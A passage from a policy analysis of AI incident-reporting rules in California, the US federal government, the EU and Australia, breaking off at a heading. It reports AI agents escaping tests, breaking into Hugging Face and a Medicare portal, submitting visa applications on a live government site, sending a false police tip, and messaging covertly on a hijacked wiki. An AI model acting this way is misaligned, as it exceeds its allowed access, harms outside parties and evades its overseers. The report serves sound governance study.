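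California has two other ways of learning about such events. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use, and must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents may report to the Attorney General, even if no one has been hurt, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them.

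### The federal guidance of October 2026

Three federal agencies jointly published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced agents. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). CISA said the guidance was aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and had reduced safeguards.

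The guidance defines a control incident by what the agent did, whether or not anyone was harmed. One or more agents must take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions must compromise either the explicit or implicit limits that the operator set on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify as a control incident, since the agents recognised the attack as outside their task.

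National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains how the agencies distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas the AI system is itself the source of a control incident. The guidance therefore treats an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example through a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads) or a backdoor planted in the model.

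This exclusion makes sense if the purpose is to learn why agents misbehave. When an agent follows an attacker's instructions, its developer has to protect it from hostile text, whereas an agent that strays without such instructions requires the developer to examine its training, task and limits. Records that mixed the two kinds of incident would hide how often agents depart from their instructions on their own.

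But organisations that suffer the damage may care little about the difference. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. He complains that the guidance addresses companies that train and test agents, though about half of the incidents he counts reached an outside party. He also wants companies to keep activity logs on the systems that agents act on, where an agent cannot rewrite them. A developer may also need a long investigation to establish whether an attacker was involved, so it makes sense to report an incident before classifying it.

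The guidance asks developers to preserve, as far as an investigation needs them:

- the model's weights, including intermediate versions saved during training
- the environment in which the agent was running, with its network logs
- actions and requests to use tools that the system refused
- time-stamped records, protected against tampering, from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's steps and reasoning

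The guidance also advises having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. These practices address problems the Hugging Face investigators faced: missing logs, altered transcripts and an analysis model that had taken part in the attack. Before restarting agents, a developer should confirm that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

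The developer should then notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those whose systems were used only to reach another target, and meet any legal duty to report. The agencies ask that it then share details of control incidents and near misses with one centre at NIST and another at the NSA. NIST plans further guidance on agent incidents, on logging, and on misuse and malfunction that involve no breach of security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

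### Twenty visa applications

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how differently the state and federal definitions work. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

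SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the episode. Nobody tampered with model weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage from twenty unprocessed forms was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception would not apply either, since nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model was trying to mislead Anthropic. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois.

Under the federal guidance, the episode looks much like a control incident, as Hoefer also concludes. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and the practice form at least implicitly limited its task. The only real doubt is whether the action was "significant". If a network filter had stopped the model from reaching the site, the attempt would probably have been a near miss that was still worth sharing.

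The useful evidence would be the record of the practice form failing to load, the model's reasoning when it looked for an alternative, and the network settings that let it reach a public website. The guidance recommends restricting agents to a list of approved network addresses, which would have blocked the submissions unless the live site was on the list. Anthropic would notify the State Department, the affected party, and could then send the details to NIST and the NSA.

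The dates suggest that small events are worth investigating. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Anadolu Agency and Axios, reports that the State Department counted one application in May and 19 in August. A developer that noticed and investigated the May application would have had about three months to prevent the rest. But a duty to report covers only what a developer has noticed, and the guidance is voluntary anyway.

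### Where the time goes

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer writes that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. That delay can be broken into stages:

- From event to detection: the model sent the tip on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's article, which cites Anthropic.
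- From detection to notice: Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October, at most a couple of weeks later.
- From notice to publication: the episode was public by 9 October, within days of the notice.

Nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. Reporting deadlines would not have shortened that period, because the 15 days in California and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois start only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. Better monitoring could have saved two months, compared with a few days at most from a shorter deadline.

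Sidhu and colleagues explain why developers miss such events. Automated filters can catch known kinds of harmful output, but some effects appear only outside the developer's systems. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In a case like Philadelphia's, the recipient of a strange message may be the first to suspect something but has no easy way to trace it to a developer.

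The largest published count of disclosure times does not separate these stages. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

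These figures come from a vendor with an interest in making the problem look serious, and they depend on which events it chose to include. The Mitiga executive, who also works for a vendor, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026, and that the real number is more than 80. Part of the difference may come from how incidents are counted. Sidhu and colleagues describe whether to count repeated failures as one incident or many as an open problem, and the visa applications could count as one, two or 20. Manifold's median may also be too low, because a list of public incidents leaves out incidents that companies have not yet disclosed.

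### The White House process and the states

The White House has asked for more than the October guidance does. After the visa applications became public, its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to repair any harm. It called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News notes that the report of this statement gave no details on how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

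At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Hoefer, this would cover more than the NIST guidance because it includes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. The Force has announced a duty to report, but there is no public sign yet of a working system with deadlines and penalties.

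In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and states that do not comply risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would establish federal incident reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Whether such an act would displace the state reporting duties depends on its final wording.

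SB 53 already allows for a federal reporting system. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal standard, and would break California law if it failed to do so. Even a voluntary federal document could therefore become binding on a company that chose it. The October guidance is unlikely to be designated, though, because it leaves the reporting of control incidents to the developer's discretion.

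### Candour and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Companies are likely to respond as lawyers at Epstein Becker Green advise in the National Law Review. The lawyers note that the federal guidance does not mention legal privilege, and they recommend running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the company can keep the findings out of court.

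Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown order. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI failures to product defects, which a manufacturer may discover before customers or regulators do. Both spoke to Buie-Moltz (2026) for *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Laseter's worry is plausible, but both men are giving expert opinions rather than measurements of how AI companies respond to liability.

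The usual proposal is a safe harbour, which would protect a company from some penalties if it reported early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit at the start and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

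The state laws offer secrecy but little protection of this kind. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but it does not bar the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it. Illinois's engrossed bill is even worse for candour, because it sends every report directly to the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer.

### How aviation protects people who report

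NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for US aviation since 1976. The system was a response to the crash of TWA flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction for the approach to the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

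Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now send reports of unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database. The aviation regulator, the FAA, does not use these reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it. However, it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

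The main evidence that the system works is that people use it. Aviation workers file tens of thousands of reports a year, and NASA issues alerts about hazards the reports reveal. This suggests that people will admit mistakes when they trust the promise of protection. It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because equipment and training improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people made it without reporting it.

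Two features of aviation reporting would transfer to AI fairly easily. The first is the separation between the body that receives reports and the body that punishes. NIST could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation, because it is not a regulator, but a state attorney general could not fill that role. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. The second feature is the limit on which incidents are protected. A safe harbour modelled on aviation would cover a breakout that the developer's monitors stopped, but not a breach of another company, so it would not leave the victims of such a breach worse off.

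The anonymity of NASA's aviation reporting system would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can disguise one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report describing 1,200 agents on a secret message board would identify OpenAI. The reporter is also usually a company, whose lawyers will read the report before it is sent. A reporting system for AI might follow the aviation model more closely if it let individual engineers report near misses confidentially, protected those engineers, and reduced penalties for employers that acted on their warnings.

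### GovAI's recommendations and their costs

In a brief of September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI makes seven recommendations for the state laws and the EU's rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to establish which agent acted and who is responsible for it.
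5. Specify the data that developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have the most immediate effect on the incidents described here. SB 53 does not exclude internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about it. But failures during testing rarely injure anyone, so in practice most of them fall below the harm threshold. The seventh would fill a different gap in California. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not require it to check whether the developer has fixed the problem.

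Wider reporting would take money and staff time, because copies of model weights and detailed logs need a lot of storage and developers' staff have to search and explain them. National Law Review warns that keeping more data can also conflict with privacy rules and a company's own policies on deleting records. But the burden would fall on few companies if the law kept California's training threshold, and developers need much of this material to find and fix their own failures. The case for wider reporting is weaker for small events from which there is nothing new to learn.

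Over-reporting is the more serious objection to including near misses. Agents in training may test their limits constantly, and the federal definition depends on what was "reasonably foreseeable", which a cautious lawyer could interpret to cover almost anything. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers' own staff already have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts. A state emergency office could easily miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

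*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. For agents, a law could require a prompt individual report whenever an agent reaches an outside system, gains access it should not have or disables a monitor. Developers could report routine blocked attempts as periodic totals, so that regulators would learn how often these occur without reading about each one.

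Security concerns limit how widely the reports can be shared. A detailed account of a breakout may explain how to repeat it, and keeping copies in three states and several federal agencies would create more opportunities for theft. California restricts reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Other developers can usually learn which safeguard failed from a public version that omits the working exploit, but that version should not be published until the affected companies have had time to fix the weakness.

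## The EU AI Office and its powers over incidents

EU law makes it mandatory to report AI incidents and lets a regulator, the AI Office, demand evidence about them. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises companies that provide general-purpose models. Its first case concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of tests in 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such events.

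### What providers must report

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. This category includes models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and the European Commission can designate others individually. The Commission notes in its answers to questions about agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model.

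The provider of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, keep track of serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
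- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of monetary damage, so it covers much smaller harms than California's clause on catastrophic risk. But if a developer catches an escaped agent before any of these things happen, it has no serious incident to report.

The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it. The Code is voluntary and sets out how a provider can comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A summary by the Future of Life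 Institute (2025) puts the shortest deadline, for the most severe incidents, at two days. After the first report, the company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A report under the Code must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the corrective measures and the root cause. That is more than most companies tell the public, judging by Manifold Security's list of incidents. To help catch incidents that the developer has missed, the Code also requires signatories to search media reports, research papers and databases for them, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

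Only the Act binds every provider. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines does not automatically break the law, though the Commission could use the missed deadline as evidence of undue delay. The Commission has also published guidelines and a template for incident reports. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act but are not binding, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

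### Whether the Hugging Face breach counts

On a plain reading of the definition, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. The attack killed or injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta add that it led to no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property, and conclude that the duty remains unclear. The clause on property comes closest to applying, because the agents copied four private code repositories, but Hugging Face still had the originals. Stealing personal data might have infringed a fundamental right, but most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no such data.

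The Commission's guidelines state that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and on that reading the attack clearly qualifies. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting breaches makes sense only if its drafters thought the same. The word "indirectly" in the Act gives the Commission some support, since stolen code or credentials can cause harm later. But the Commission would still have to identify one of the four harms listed in the Act, because guidelines and a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to a statute.

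OpenAI could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to the internal research model that ran most of the agents in the attack, because it never released that model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions.

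The Commission has given two accounts of when a provider's duties apply, and they are difficult to reconcile. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would apply the rules only once a model had escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, and not during testing. The official's account would leave a developer with no duty to prevent an escape until it had happened. The account given to Soares is more useful for safety, but it is hard to see how it covers a model that the developer never intends to sell.

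OpenAI cannot use this defence for all of its agents, because some of them ran on a public model. The Commission may not need to settle the reporting question. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would concern whether the companies had taken the danger of a breakout seriously beforehand, so the four harms would matter much less.

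### The first case so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The officials spoke on 31 July, two days before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and left open whether they would follow up formally.

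The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, later said that about ten developers had received questions about safety, in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Roughly 20 other companies received questions about copyright and training data. The safety requests covered security, testing by outsiders, and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

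Two more OpenAI incidents, both from the spring, then came to light. In one, models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required on this incident.

In the other, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months, passing messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not tell journalists when it received the report, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. TNW points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm from the takeover, and that outside researchers discovered it.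 OpenAI has therefore reported at least one event that may not meet the definition, and the Commission believes it failed to report another that did.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta, who cite that article, write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. Hardwareluxx, describing the same article, reports only that the Commission found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient and demanded more information, without finding that either had broken the law.

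The Commission's description supports the limited account. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a binding set of procedural rules, makes opening proceedings a separate step, which the Commission takes when it is considering a fine. Bloomberg's sources expected it to take that step in December or January. They also said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. The answer could decide whether the Act applies, if the Commission adopts the view of the official who said this depends on effects in the EU market.

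### What the Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had these powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises mainly through the AI Office:

- *Requests for information.* It can demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, and can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It also reserves the right to interview staff and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026).
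- *Evaluation of models.* It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The July regulation lets it ask for the model's weights, the source code and the infrastructure on which the model runs, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track its tests.
- *Restriction of market access.* It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
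- *Urgent interim measures.* If there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.
- *Fines.* The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to take corrective measures.

For OpenAI, the maximum would be slightly under €400 million on 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, against $1 million in California.

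These powers would fill several gaps in the inquiry by METR and Redwood. OpenAI would not be able to exclude its safeguards from an investigation, as it did in its agreement with those investigators. The Commission could ask for access to the research model that OpenAI locked away, and run the experiments that the investigators could not. But OpenAI would probably argue that the Commission has no authority over a model that was never on the market. The dispute about unreleased models therefore affects the Commission's access to evidence as well as the duty to report.

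Removing a model from the European market is a poor remedy for a breakout, because it would not stop a developer from testing the same model elsewhere. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer has solved the problem.

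Enforcement is also slow and politically awkward. The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and ZDFheute expects a full procedure to take months or years. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months to test the most important models, partly because of the American export controls in June. An official conceded that this could happen again.

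### A law written for products

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace many of these difficulties to the Act's design. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before agents were in wide use. They say lawmakers assumed that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. An agent that plans, uses outside tools and adapts fits none of these assumptions well.

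The paper's main example is a small shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person. With better models and tools, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. The test in one office did not reliably predict what the agent would do in another. Much of the AI Act relies on assessments before release, which may not reliably predict how agents behave later.

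Gardhouse and colleagues see four weaknesses in the institutions that enforce the Act.

One concern about the EU's rules is that they rely on companies to regulate themselves. Standards and codes leave providers a lot of discretion, and industry helps write the standards. For example, providers must report incidents, but they decide whether an event qualifies and when to send the report.

Authority is also split between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities, which supervise most of the systems that other companies build with those models. If a start-up's agent running on OpenAI's model deleted a customer's files, a national authority would examine the agent and the AI Office would examine the model, though the cause might lie in how the agent and the model worked together. The split is less of a problem for the breakouts of 2026.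 Mondaq notes that the AI Office also supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so it would not have to share a case about OpenAI's own agents.

Technical staff are scarce too. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). These numbers are respectable for a new regulator, but the office has about ten leading developers to question, and three specialists from METR and Redwood spent about a month on one incident.

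The remaining weakness is that regulators check documents and test models at intervals, whereas agents act continuously. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to supervise agents or intervene in their actions.

The Commission denies that it needs new rules, and a spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and mentions agents among the tools that companies build on general-purpose models. The Code requires signatories to consider a model's autonomy and its use in agents when they manage risk. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the legal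 powers were sufficient but that the AI Office lacked political backing, resources and expertise.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Act ignores agents. It is also too early to count the absence of fines as a failure, since the powers were four months old in early December. But fixing the definition of a serious incident or the exemption for testing would require a court to interpret them or lawmakers to amend them. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

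### Who can stop a running agent

Fines and withdrawals come after an incident. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, considers the hours when an agent is still doing harm. Perez asks who may halt a running system, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

The AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. This rule covers few agents at present. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent is not automatically high-risk, because the category depends on intended use in areas such as education or justice. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

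Providing a stop button is not enough. In February 2026, a man became caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and people walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An escalator is the easiest case because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. Perez contrasts it with a chemical plant, which operators must shut down in the right order, and a railway, where stopping one train affects others. With AI agents, several companies may each control part of the system, stopping it in one place may leave copies running elsewhere, and the agent may work around attempts to stop it.

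Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify reports of about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that he kept, nobody stopped the system. The true share may be lower, because reports may not mention that somebody switched a system off. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the models also identified what was missing. For agents this was mostly the technical capacity to stop, and for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal authority. Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when a system may restart.

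The Hugging Face breach does not fit the finding about technical capacity very well. OpenAI had the means to end the test on 27 June but did not understand what the agents were doing.

The Commission could not have issued an order in time either. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to them only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Until then, no authority could have known which company to order. The interim measures in the July regulation are also meant to keep a model off the market, and they probably would not let the Commission halt a test inside a laboratory.

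A government can quickly stop a model when it knows which one it wants stopped and a single company hosts it. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 after the American order, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. But Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so the order, which was aimed at foreigners, cut off all users.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at each point where someone can halt it. He would also give authorities an emergency power over infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators a right to the evidence they need to justify a stop. An infrastructure order could have helped in July, because a cloud or network company can block harmful traffic before anyone knows whose agents are sending it. The order could also cut off innocent customers, so the law would need to provide for quick review.

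He also wants plans for when a stop fails, and rules on when a system may restart. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after the repairs of early July, the agents had a new message board by the next evening. Requiring OpenAI to show an outside body that the repairs worked might have prevented the attack, even if no authority had the power to stop it once it was under way.

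## Australia's response to the Medicare portal incident

Australia had no AI law when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics website in June 2026. OpenAI, an American company, held most of the evidence, and the Australian government learned of the intrusion from an email almost twelve weeks later.

The government had earlier abandoned proposed guardrails for high-risk AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The plan gave a new AI Safety Institute A$30 million to monitor harms and advise ministers, but no statutory powers. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared relying on existing laws to regulating drones with road rules. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan because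 it started by looking for gaps in existing law.

In August 2025, a group that had consulted 64 experts reported that no Australian regulator was addressing the risks of general-purpose AI, according to the press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025). The experts' top priority was to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks or bioweapons, but the June 2026 intrusion had no malicious user behind it.

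### From the intrusion to the notice

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions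 sent through the portal's public reporting page.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion only nine days after the email arrived.

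The intrusion went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline would have helped more here than it would have with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. California's 15-day deadline would have brought the notice forward by about two weeks, and New York's 72-hour deadline by almost four weeks, if either law had covered an intrusion this mild.

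OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI also had better contacts than the public inbox it emailed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

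Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why Australian government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### How many systems the agents entered

Press accounts differ on how many government systems were involved, partly because OpenAI kept finding more and journalists counted different things. In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of four systems. In early October OpenAI disclosed a fifth, a database of bushfire history in New South Wales, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*.

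| System | What its models did, according to OpenAI | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal (Services Australia) | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Break-in |
| Fire history service (New South Wales parks service) | Used queries beyond the service's intended purpose to gather unpublished summary statistics | Misuse of a public service |
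| Health reporting system (Victoria) | Found an exposed access key and retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics | Unclear, depending on the agency's access policies |
| Crime mapping tool (New South Wales) | Sent requests through the public tool, which returned settings, logs and website metadata | Through a public tool |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and failed to get past access controls | No compromise |

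The models interacted with five systems, broke into one, and got unpublished statistics from at least one other. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that they read anyone's medical or criminal records.

Two official statements look wrong in light of this account. On 24 September, Marles said that the agent had behaved on the three other websites then known "in a way that a member of the public might", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), but members of the public do not usually try to bypass access controls. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its account of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Unless OpenAI corrected this privately, Services Australia had misleading advice for 18 days, which gave it less reason to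 replace its credentials.

An early notice will often contain mistakes of this kind, because the developer is still investigating. A reporting law can allow for them by requiring updates, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

### Why nobody has faced charges

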